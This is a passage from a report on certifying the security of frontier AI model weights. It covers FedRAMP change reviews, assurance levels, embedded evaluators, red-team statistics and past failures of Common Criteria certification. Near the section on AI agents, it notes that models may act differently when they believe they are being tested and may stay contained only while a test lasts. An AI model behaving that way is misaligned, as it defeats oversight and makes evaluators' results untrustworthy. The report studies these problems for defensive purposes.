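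**Suspension and withdrawal.** In July 2026 FedRAMP emailed the security contacts of its certified services to see whether they would answer. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded and named the ten that did not. Those ten had until 4 August to submit a corrective plan or face revocation on 5 August. The test was very simple, but it shows a certifying body acting on a published timetable against well-known companies, including a branch of Accenture.

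FedRAMP has also proposed escalating penalties for repeated monitoring failures, with a public warning at the third failure and revocation at the fifth. Five failures would be too many for a fault that exposes model weights, because a thief needs only one opportunity. Mitch and colleagues suggest 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one, followed by fines and, in severe cases, a halt to training or deployment.

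Grounding an aircraft keeps it from crashing, but a model can still be stolen after it stops serving customers, because its weights remain in storage. The corrective plan should therefore state what happens to the weights. The developer might delete the copy at the failed site, move it to a certified site, or limit access to a few people until the repairs are finished.

The grounds for suspension also need to be public. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide after another company reported a jailbreak. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, criticises the government for later lifting the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed. The dispute concerned the model's refusals more than its security, but customers of a deployment suspended over security would face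 the same uncertainty.

### Can each release get a short review?

The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into one score. The median model to top the index has held first place for only about seven weeks, and most certification takes far longer.

| Process | Time | Seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP review of a new product, according to a software trade association in 2023 | 12 to 18 months | 7 to 11 |
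| FedRAMP approval of a significant change, from the same source | 4 to 12 months | 2 to 7 |
| FedRAMP's final review alone, 2025 | Under 30 days | Less than 1 |
| FAA amended type certificate | 3 to 5 years | 22 to 37 |

The FedRAMP figures come from FedRAMP (2025), which quoted the trade association's complaint and acknowledged that final authorisations had taken more than a year. The aircraft figure comes from the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*. The 30-day figure excludes any months a provider spends on preparation and independent assessment. But the seven weeks cover all developers' models, so a single company may release less often, and an evaluator can do some of the work during training. Even so, a certifying body that repeated the whole process for every release would often finish after the model was out of date.

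The proposed answer is to give the slow-changing parts certifications that last for years and to review only what changed in each release, which is called a "delta review". FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) comes close to this, and it divides changes into four types.

| Type of change | What the provider must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | No formal notice | Ordinary patches, extra capacity |
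| Adaptive | Notify within 10 business days after finishing | Adding a model to an approved AI service, if federal customer data reaches no new services |
| Transformative | Notify 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after verification | An AI feature that uses customer data in a new way, such as training on it |
| Change of class | Apply for a new certification | Moving to a higher level |

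FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the older process, in which the provider first discussed a change with the responsible official. If they agreed it was more than routine, the provider wrote a formal request and engaged an assessor. The White House budget office later demanded that providers be free to make individual changes without advance approval.

A new model can therefore go live on an approved service before FedRAMP hears about it. A transformative change requires 30 business days' notice, which takes up six of the seven weeks, so a developer would have to give notice while the model was still in training.

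These categories protect customer data, and a certificate against weight theft needs different ones. Replacing a model with a far more capable one may change nothing for the customer's data while making the weights much more attractive to a foreign intelligence service. A delta review for weights could ask five questions:

1. Is the smallest useful copy of the weights smaller than the one the evaluator assumed?
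2. Will any new site, company or group of staff hold or reach a copy?
3. Has the software or firmware that handles the weights changed?
4. Does the model have new tools or network access?
5. Has it crossed a capability threshold that requires a higher level of protection?

If every answer is no, the evaluator could confirm this within days from records and a few spot checks. If any answer is yes, the affected part would need re-evaluation before release.

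Without the first question, an evaluator could overlook a change that seems harmless. Suppose the evaluator approved an outbound limit of 127 kbit/s because a thief would need a year to copy the model's 0.5 TB of weights. The developer then releases a model with only 0.1 TB of weights on the same machines. The building, software and limit are unchanged, but a thief now needs only about 73 days.

Small changes can also add up. Aviation rules class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, balance, structural strength or reliability, according to *Changes to Type Certificates* in the eCFR, an online edition of US regulations. The FAA tightened its rules because a series of incremental changes had produced aircraft significantly different from the original, according to a notice reproduced in vLex's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed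 Products*. It still let manufacturers avoid proving unaffected areas again. The FAA worked from 2012 to 2017 to certify the Boeing 737 MAX as an amended version of an existing design, and two of the aircraft crashed within about two years of approval.

With a release every seven weeks, a three-year facility certificate would span about 22 releases. If each review compares a model only with its predecessor, no evaluator examines the total change. Each review should instead compare the model with the last deployment that an evaluator examined in full, and a new full evaluation should follow after a fixed period or once a set number of parts have changed.

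Someone must also decide the type of each change. Under FedRAMP's new rules, providers classify their own changes and keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. Self-classification is fast, but a developer close to a launch date has a reason to choose the lighter category. The certifying body could check a random sample of classifications and stop letting a developer self-classify if it abuses the system. FedRAMP already reserves the right to require a provider under a corrective plan to get approval before making changes.

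The delta review looks sound when a model moves onto a certified platform and none of the five questions comes up, but there is almost no evidence of how the review performs in practice. FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under 20x only in November 2026, according to the changelog of FedRAMP (2026), and providers with existing certificates don't have to follow the new change rules until January 2027.

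### When a model needs more protection

A more capable model is worth more to a thief and can do more harm once stolen, so a certificate adequate for one release may be too weak for the next. The scheme needs a trigger that raises the required security level.

Mitch and colleagues base their certification stages on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers who use more than 10^26 operations would have to defend against states and undergo government penetration tests. Those who use between 10^23 and 10^26 would have to meet a fixed baseline and have yearly audits, and those who use fewer would certify themselves. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which gives them some time to prepare.

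Compute becomes a worse measure of ability each year because better techniques keep lowering the amount needed to reach a given ability. If that amount halves every eight months, as it roughly did until 2023, a model that needed 10^26 operations one year would need about 3.5 × 10^25 a year later. It would then fall into the middle tier, although it would be just as useful to a thief.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified US test of cyber abilities. Participating developers give the government access to a model above the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends outside assessors from federally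 funded research centres. A classified threshold also makes planning harder, because a developer can't easily tell how close its next model will be to it.

Requiring certification only at release is too late to prevent earlier theft, because the weights exist from the end of training and useful snapshots exist before then. RAND expects its level 3 controls to take six to 12 months to add, so a developer that waited for a test result would leave the model under the old protection for at least half a year. Delaying the release would not prevent theft during that time. The developer should forecast the model's abilities before a large training run and obtain the matching certificate before the run starts. Anthropic acted on a similar principle in May 2025, when it activated stricter protections for a model before it had established that the model required them.

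### Release in steps and expiry

Sexton recommends giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure a new model before everyone else, and making decisions to block or release a model time-limited and, where possible, reversible. Certification could be staged in the same way, moving from internal use to government testers, then selected partners, then the general public.

Each step of a release adds accounts, and some add copies of the weights. Starting with 50 organisations gives the monitoring team less traffic to examine and fewer accounts to protect from hijacking, but it does not reduce the risk from an insider who can already reach the weights. If the next step puts the model on another cloud provider's platform, the evaluator has to examine that platform first. The choice of early partners also matters, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that the executive order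 gives no public criteria for it.

Certificates should expire at different times because their evidence goes out of date at different speeds. A plausible schedule would be three years for the organisation and facility certificates, one year for the platform certificate, and six months or until the next release, whichever comes first, for the deployment certificate. These periods are illustrative, and nobody has the frontier AI data needed to determine them. An expiry date requires the developer to show that the deployment still qualifies. Otherwise, the certifying body has to find proof that it no longer does, which can be slow if the developer controls the evidence.

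Under FedRAMP, a provider that stops its security work after certification loses its certificate. FedRAMP now calls this work "ongoing certification" for most purposes instead of "continuous monitoring", partly because many people had come to think that monitoring just meant vulnerability scans. When its rules change, FedRAMP gives providers time to adapt. It says services that don't meet its new vulnerability rules can keep their certificates under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which it will revoke them. A frontier scheme would need similar transitions, since a developer can't rebuild a facility within a month of a standard changing.

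### Do the stages slow defenders and favour large firms?

Every stage takes time. If a hospital or power company can use only certified deployments, it may be defending itself with last year's model while criminals use a newer one. FedRAMP's history shows that this can happen. At the start of its 2025 financial year, it had a backlog of nearly 90 services and planned to complete only 50 authorisations. FedRAMP also acknowledged that its requirements had in effect forced companies to build separate government versions, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones.

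The new change rules partly address this objection. Providers can install ordinary patches without notice, and in an emergency they can make even a transformative change first and complete the paperwork and assessment afterwards. FedRAMP also cleared its backlog in 2025 by moving nearly all its staff to the task and no longer trying to eliminate every risk during final review. This suggests that much of the delay came from having too few reviewers and from trying to eliminate every risk, although a faster review may also find less. Early release to defenders also helps, provided their platforms are certified before the launch.

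The burden on small firms is harder to remove. Mitch and colleagues report that many companies with fewer than 50 employees find US defence security rules a serious barrier, because they lack security teams and must keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training. Some give up defence work. The usual remedies are lighter requirements for lower-risk firms, free advice, and flexibility in how firms meet the requirements.

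These remedies work for a small firm with a modest model. But a small firm with a frontier model holds weights worth as much to a thief as a large competitor's, so a lighter standard would make it the easier target. It can save money by renting space in a certified facility and paying mainly for the evaluation of its own staff, software and releases. However, this makes it dependent on a few large cloud providers, some of which sell competing models.

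## What can an outside evaluator verify?

At every stage of certification, an evaluator has to check the developer's security claims. An evaluator can check some in an afternoon by reading a configuration file. Checking others would require an attack lasting years, and a few are impossible for any outsider to check. Security claims fall into five types, according to how an evaluator can check them.

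| Type of claim | Example | How to check it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and configurations | Two people must approve access to the weights | Inspection: read the policy, look at the settings, watch one person try alone | Whether the settings are the same next week, or on machines nobody inspected |
| Behaviour under attack | An intruder on a serving machine can't send the weights out | Testing | Attacks that the testers didn't try |
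| Small components | The key server never releases a key without two approvals | Formal proof | Mistakes in the specification, and faults in the hardware underneath |
| Conduct over time | The security team investigates every alarm within an hour | Logs, interviews, evaluators who work on site | Events that nobody logged or mentioned |
| Facts beyond the evidence | No state has got in | No method settles it | Whether the claim is true |

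An evaluator can inspect a single setting easily and reliably, and the usual mistake is to generalise from it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and give the example of an auditor who examines a well-controlled flagship product but not a riskier system, such as a customised copy in a customer's data centre. Similarly, an evaluator can visit every site listed as holding the weights and still miss a copy stored elsewhere. Comparing the list with records of large file transfers would help, because terabytes are hard to move without leaving a trace, but only if the records are complete.

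Formal proof gives the strongest evidence but covers the smallest part of the system. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, whose developers published a proof in 2009 that the code meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of serving software would take more than 2,000 person-years, so proof suits a key server or a bandwidth limiter far better than a whole deployment. A computer can recheck a finished proof quickly, which leaves the evaluator to judge the specification.

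To verify conduct over time, the evaluator needs logs that the developer can't rewrite, so copies must go to a separate store as events happen. The evaluator also needs to talk to staff. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying "These auditors need access to people, primarily." He thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. But he also warns that auditors who get a desk and join the Friday drinks find it harder to criticise their new friends. Replacing the resident team periodically would reduce this risk, but it would also remove people who have just learned how the company works.

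A failed search is weak evidence for a claim such as "no state has got in", because skilled intruders hide well. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20 per cent belief that a state is already inside, and that a search of the logs and machines would find such an intruder 30 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 15 per cent. The evaluator can get better evidence by staging intrusions and counting how many the developer's monitoring catches, although staged intrusions resemble only the attacks the evaluator can think of. A certificate should therefore state which logs the evaluator searched, for which dates, and how many staged intrusions the monitoring caught, but never that nobody has broken in.

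### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two evaluators can check the same claim and deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how long they spent and what they saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference. The AALs measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, while RAND's security levels measure the strength of the protection. The readiness estimates date from January 2026.

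| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a permitted conclusion | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, statements from the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's internals, records of computing use and past incidents, interviews across teams | The auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
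| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, authority to examine any system or decision, continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, short-notice inspections, several independently chosen teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

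The levels differ mainly in how they treat dishonesty. AAL-1 auditors largely trust the company's statements. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors can catch most concealment, though not a sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself. AAL-4 auditors assume that the company is well funded and trying to cheat, and their methods include paying whistleblowers and taking hardware samples apart to look for tampering.

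Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The timelines for reaching those two levels depend on significant investment starting soon.

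AAL-1 is of little use for certifying protection against theft, because an auditor who can only query a model learns almost nothing about who can copy its files. AAL-2 is the lowest level that includes finding basic failures of security controls, so it is a sensible minimum for a claim of SL3. A claim of SL5 is harder to support because a top state adversary may have placed someone among the staff who answer the evaluator's questions and maintain the logs, and only AAL-4 accounts for deception on that scale. No evaluator could therefore have provided suitable assurance for an SL5 claim in January 2026, even if a developer had built the required facility.

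By late 2026, developers were giving outside evaluators deeper access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it shows outsiders the evidence and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company.

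The terms at OpenAI are narrower. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. He also quotes a term requiring Apollo to get OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, before relying on what staff say in conversation. This term might prevent mistakes, but it makes interviews less useful for finding out what management doesn't want to confirm.

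Even the better arrangements fall short of AAL-2 for security. Anthropic's description concerns the risks of building its models, and OpenAI's covers alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended), safeguards and monitoring. An evaluator of security against theft would focus on storage systems, administrators and outbound links. The engagements do show that a developer can give outsiders access and keep working, which was an open question a year earlier.

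### Time-boxed evaluation

In a time-boxed evaluation, the evaluator gets a fixed amount of time and reports whatever it finds. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies products this way, usually giving a laboratory 25 to 35 working days spread over about two months. The laboratory checks that the product does what its documents describe, then spends the remaining time attacking the parts that look weakest. The cost and finishing date are predictable, which is a large advantage for a developer that releases models every few weeks. An evaluation that ends only when the laboratory is satisfied doesn't offer that predictability.

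The objection is that the test budget limits how long testers work but not how long attackers do. Ten testers working for eight weeks, for example, put in about 1.5 person-years. The illustrative comparison below uses RAND's headcounts and assumes that "several" means four weeks for the second class, four months for the third and two years for the fifth.

| Attacker class | Illustrative effort | Compared with the test |
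|---|---|---|
| OC2, one professional | 0.08 person-years | The testers put in 20 times as much |
| OC3, ten criminals | 3.3 person-years | The attackers put in about twice as much |
| OC4, a routine state operation | 100 person-years | The attackers put in 65 times as much |
| OC5, a top-priority state operation | 2,000 person-years | The attackers put in 1,300 times as much |

An eight-week test therefore simulates an attack by a criminal gang fairly well but one by an intelligence service very poorly. Even this comparison overstates the test's realism, because a state starts with tools and access it has built up over years.

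Testers can make up some of the difference if the developer gives them a head start, such as the designs and source code, or a working account that a real attacker might need six months to steal. Testers who start inside the network can learn a great deal about the inner defences in eight weeks, but not how hard it is to get inside, so the evaluator has to assume that a strong attacker could.

Evaluators who work inside the company also have limited time and staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement, which is much longer than the outside investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Those investigators started with two days on site and ended with six, according to Mother Jones. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company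 Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, while Anthropic has six researchers. He says that in his own audits of large organisations, two auditors make real findings in the areas they reach, and he calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". A report could avoid false assurance by listing the systems that nobody examined as well as the ones that passed.

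### Red teams that imitate known attackers

Banks undergo a more realistic kind of test. Under CBEST, which the Bank of England introduced in 2014, a threat-intelligence company first studies who would want to attack a particular bank and how those groups work. A red team, a group of hired attackers, then uses the same methods against the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so it also measures whether the defenders notice the attack. Since January 2025, EU law has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo such a test at least every three years.

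For a frontier deployment, the intelligence stage might identify a foreign intelligence service that recruits data-centre technicians. The red team would then start with a technician's badge and permissions and try to reach the weights. This test would be much more informative than a general search for software flaws, and the threat model already lists the attackers to imitate.

Red-team tests are limited because they copy attackers who have already been caught or studied, and because the red team has to obey the law. RAND lists bribery, extortion and armed break-ins among the ways to steal model weights, but no testing company can use them. The developer can ask an employee to play a corrupt technician, which shows how much damage such a person could do but not whether a real technician would take a bribe. An evaluator has to judge that from vetting records and interviews, which are much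 weaker evidence than the rest of the test provides.

Live testing is risky because a mistake could interrupt the service or expose the real weights. The developer can reduce the risk by storing a dummy file of the same size in the same system, behind the same controls, and asking the red team to steal that instead.

### What thirty failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team makes 30 independent attempts to copy the dummy file and fails every time. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. The evaluator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 10 per cent per attempt. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

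A ceiling of 10 per cent is high for an asset that a thief needs to steal only once. To lower it to 1 per cent, the team would need about 300 failed attempts, which would take nearly six years if each attempt takes a week.

Thirty attempts are also rarely independent. If the team tried six variations on each of five ideas, and each idea's variations succeed or fail together, the evaluator effectively has only five attempts, and the ceiling on the success rate is about 45 per cent. A developer that repairs a flaw during the test also changes the system, so the earlier attempts may no longer count. Most importantly, the ceiling applies only to attackers like the testers. Thirty failures by a team with public tools place no limit on the success rate of an agency that knows of a secret flaw in the accelerator's firmware.

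The evaluator can learn more from the same effort by testing each layer of defence separately, assuming that the previous one has failed. After 30 failed attempts against each of three layers, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of getting through all three is about 0.1 per cent, if the layers fail independently. Often they don't, since one administrator's stolen password might open all three. Looking for shared weaknesses of that kind is probably a better use of the testers' time than making more attempts on each layer.

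### Security cases

None of these methods produces a complete answer, so someone has to combine the results. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, operators write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A security case does the same for protection against attackers. The earlier test of a bandwidth limiter, for example, could support the claim that an intruder who controls a serving machine needs at least a year to copy the weights out over the network. The argument needs four supporting claims:

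1. Every outbound path passes through the bandwidth limiter. The evidence is an inspection of the cabling and a test with dummy data.
2. Nobody can raise the limit from inside the protected area. The evidence is a proof about the limiter's software.
3. The smallest useful copy of the weights is 0.5 TB. The evidence is the developer's own experiments with compression.
4. The weights have no other route out over a network, such as a backup link. The evidence is an inspection and a search of the transfer logs.

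Writing the argument out this way makes its weakest step easy to find. Here it is probably the third, because someone may soon invent better compression. Doubts about the steps also add up. An evaluator who is 95 per cent sure of each of four independent claims should be only about 81 per cent sure of a conclusion that needs all four, and about 60 per cent sure if there are ten.

Brundage and colleagues include such arguments in their scheme. At AAL-2, auditors verify most or all aspects of the cases the company supplies, and at AAL-3 they directly verify everything material. Brundage and colleagues also call for research into a single case covering a whole organisation's safety and security.

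A security case is prone to bias because its author is trying to reach a particular conclusion. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The public review in 2009 found the case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. Security cases face a further difficulty because attackers, unlike accidental faults, deliberately look for whatever the argument leaves out. A certifying body could pay a second team to argue that the weights can be stolen, and ask the developer to respond. This makes the evaluation slower and more expensive, but it gives someone a reason to look for what the developer's case omits.

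### The evaluator as a way in

Every method above works better with more access, and every evaluator with access is another person an attacker can target. Hurel and colleagues map this risk in a matrix of access types and ways to exploit them. They rate the risk as low, medium or high, where high means the attack would be much harder without that access. The work draws on three workshops and consultations, with 39 experts in all, and Google supported it. They call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them.

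| What the evaluator can reach | Risks with a high rating | Does an evaluator of theft protection need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Bypassing the model's safety controls | Rarely |
| The model's internals, read only | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | No, a dummy file will do |
| The model's internals, with power to change them | Manipulating the model, bypassing safety controls, weaponisation, access that continues after the work ends | No |
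| Training data | Reconstructing how the developer built the model, accidental exposure | Rarely |
| Results of earlier evaluations | Accidental exposure | Yes |
| The computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that continues after the work ends | Yes |

The last column is a judgement about certification and does not come from the matrix, which Hurel and colleagues designed for model evaluations. It suggests that a security evaluator can do without the most dangerous kind of access, the power to change the model, but still needs access to the infrastructure, where Hurel and colleagues think access is hardest to detect and revoke. The evaluator's report is also sensitive, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would save an attacker months of work.

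Sharing a model with outsiders can lead to leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and somebody soon published the full model, including its weights, on a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, passwords that expire automatically, a check on the evaluator's own security before the work starts, and a search for forgotten accounts when it ends. Evaluators' test environments can also fail. In August 2026, after incidents during outside cyber evaluations of its models, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of such tests, when it allows internet access, and what isolation it expects.

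Developers also worry that evaluators will leave with knowledge of their trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report, describes talks about having the developer's employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers simultaneously. Observation would protect trade secrets, but it conflicts with the advice of Brundage and colleagues, who want test environments where the company can neither watch nor influence the tests. An observed red team would lose the element of surprise, and staff might speak less freely in front of a colleague. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer control what information evaluators take away, but keep the developer out of the tests. Software that runs an evaluation inside secure hardware could help by keeping each side's secrets from the other.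 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Secrecy also limits what the public learns from a successful evaluation. Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Some redaction is unavoidable for a security certificate, because the full report would help thieves. The certifying body therefore has to see the unredacted version, and the public version should state which claims the redactions affect.

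### Too few qualified people

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. For a frontier deployment, that would include experts in AI, chip firmware, networks, building security and detecting spies. The people who know AI best often hold shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit but allow recent employees to do narrow technical work on one.

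The shortage is worse at the highest levels of protection. Much of what governments know about top state attackers is secret, so a realistic imitation of OC5 needs people with security clearances. Most of those with direct experience work for intelligence agencies or their contractors, and governments can take many months to clear anyone new. Countries also don't readily accept each other's clearances, so a British laboratory might be unable to see American intelligence about the attackers it is supposed to imitate. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to need government involvement, partly for this reason. A government that wants SL5 certificates may have to lend the evaluators its own specialists, who would otherwise be defending government systems.

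### Do AI agents make testing deeper?

AI agents could relieve part of the shortage. The break-ins of summer 2026 are unintended evidence that agents can attack real targets. An evaluator could have hundreds of agents test a developer's software for weeks and cover far more of it than ten people could.

More attempts don't necessarily lower the statistical ceiling. A thousand copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, so their failures are less independent than those of different human teams. Agents also can't walk into a building or befriend a technician, and much of a state attacker's advantage comes from doing such things. Using models from several developers would help with the blind spots and avoid testing a company's defences with its own product.

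Agents have been less reliable at judging evidence. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and it said the agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in August that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. This may matter less for penetration testing, because a person can check whether an agent really obtained the dummy file. It is much riskier to rely on an agent to read six months of logs and conclude that nothing happened, because nobody can easily check that conclusion.

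The summer's incidents show that agents used to test security also need containment, so the evaluator has to limit their network access and watch them throughout. An agent may also behave differently when it is itself being tested. Krywko reports that Transluce found frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but a model that recognises a containment test may stay inside its limits only while the test lasts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests on the finished model come too late to catch incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. To check a containment claim, an evaluator needs to examine the environments where the developer runs unfinished models every day and the records of what those models did outside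 announced tests.

If a new model finds flaws that last year's testers missed, a certificate based on last year's test is weaker even if the deployment hasn't changed, because attackers can buy or steal the same tools. A certifying body could keep the test set-up and run the newest available agents against it after every major model release, which would cost far less than hiring the human team again.

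## How well has security certification worked elsewhere?

Older certification schemes have a mixed record. Evaluators missed serious flaws in security chips for years, and attackers have broken into organisations that had recently passed an assessment. There is some evidence that certification helps. Products that laboratories examined more thoroughly tend to have less severe flaws, and certified companies make fewer insurance claims. But companies choose whether to seek a certificate, so part of the difference in claims would probably exist without certification.

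### Certified products that researchers broke

Common Criteria grades how thoroughly a laboratory examines a product, from EAL1 to EAL7. A plus sign after the grade means the vendor has added stricter requirements. The search for vulnerabilities has its own grade, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5. A product graded AVA_VAN.5 should resist attackers with a great deal of skill, time and equipment.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, reported a flaw in a software library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library generated RSA keys from pairs of secret prime numbers with a recognisable structure, so an attacker could work out the private key from the public key alone. For a 2048-bit key, a common length, this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in computing. The team confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher.

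The evaluation covered the library that contained this flaw. A certification report by BSI (2012), Germany's cybersecurity agency, lists the faulty version in the certified product's title. The product passed at EAL5+ with the top grade for vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). BSI (2015) certified a related chip at EAL6+ with the same version still available as an option. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw by statistically analysing many keys, without taking a chip apart, so a laboratory could have run the same test. Under the heading "Certified is not Secure", Ansper (2017) told an Estonian audience that certification doesn't show a product to be secure against all threats. That is true in general, but it is a weak excuse here because the library's job was to generate safe keys.

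Two years later, researchers found a different kind of leak in Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which store a computer's keys and often serve as its root of trust. *TPM-FAIL* reported that some TPMs took slightly more or less time to produce a signature depending on secret values. The researchers recovered a private key from Intel's firmware TPM in less than two minutes, using about 1,300 signatures. They needed fewer than 40,000 to recover the key from an STMicroelectronics chip certified at EAL4+. The protection profile for these devices explicitly includes timing attacks, but the evaluators still missed the leak.

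In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab disclosed a flaw called EUCLEAK in another part of Infineon's library. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes it as a subtle leak through electromagnetic signals. It affects the YubiKey 5, a small device that many technology companies use for staff logins. An attacker who got hold of one could copy its secret key with about €11,000 of equipment, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*.

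A reader comment under Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes Roche's estimate that the affected chips and library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, all at AVA_VAN 4 or 5. If each evaluation had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, there would have been about a 98 per cent chance that at least one found it. The evaluators more likely shared a blind spot or relied on earlier work on the same code.

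A flaw in a chip doesn't break every product that contains it. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that some German identity cards use the affected Infineon chips but are not vulnerable.

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two payment terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, that shops across Britain used to read customers' cards and PINs. Visa had certified both. According to Daily Scoop Online's *Researchers hack 'tamper-proof' PIN terminals* (2008), Visa's criteria required that defeating the tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that planting a PIN-stealing bug take more than ten hours or set off the detection. Both terminals were much easier to defeat than these criteria required.

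ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* describes how researchers reached through the Ingenico terminal's SIM card compartment and used a paperclip, a needle and a short wire to tap the line between the card and the terminal. The tamper protection did not stop them, and the line carried the PIN unencrypted. Visa's criteria covered this kind of attack, so the flaw was within the scope of the certification. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) blamed both the design of the terminals and the certification process in a follow-up article, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*.

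### More than 5,000 certificates compared with known flaws

Individual failures attract attention, so they are a poor guide to how often certification fails. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software compared each product's name, vendor and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the researchers reviewed the matches for a sample of 100 certificates and judged 89 per cent of those matches correct.

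The team found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5 per cent) and 274 of the archived ones (7 per cent). These figures are almost certainly too low, because the software could match only 684 certificates to a product name in the database. More than half of those 684 had a known vulnerability, but the share among all certified products is probably lower, because a product often enters the database only after someone reports a flaw in it.

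About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The rest were already public, though the vendor may have patched some of them before the evaluation. The most common types, such as buffer overflows and failures to check input, were much the same as those in open-source software.

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that went through more demanding evaluations had fewer or milder flaws. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

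| Measure of scrutiny | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade (EAL) | −0.02, no significant relationship | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03, no significant relationship | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |

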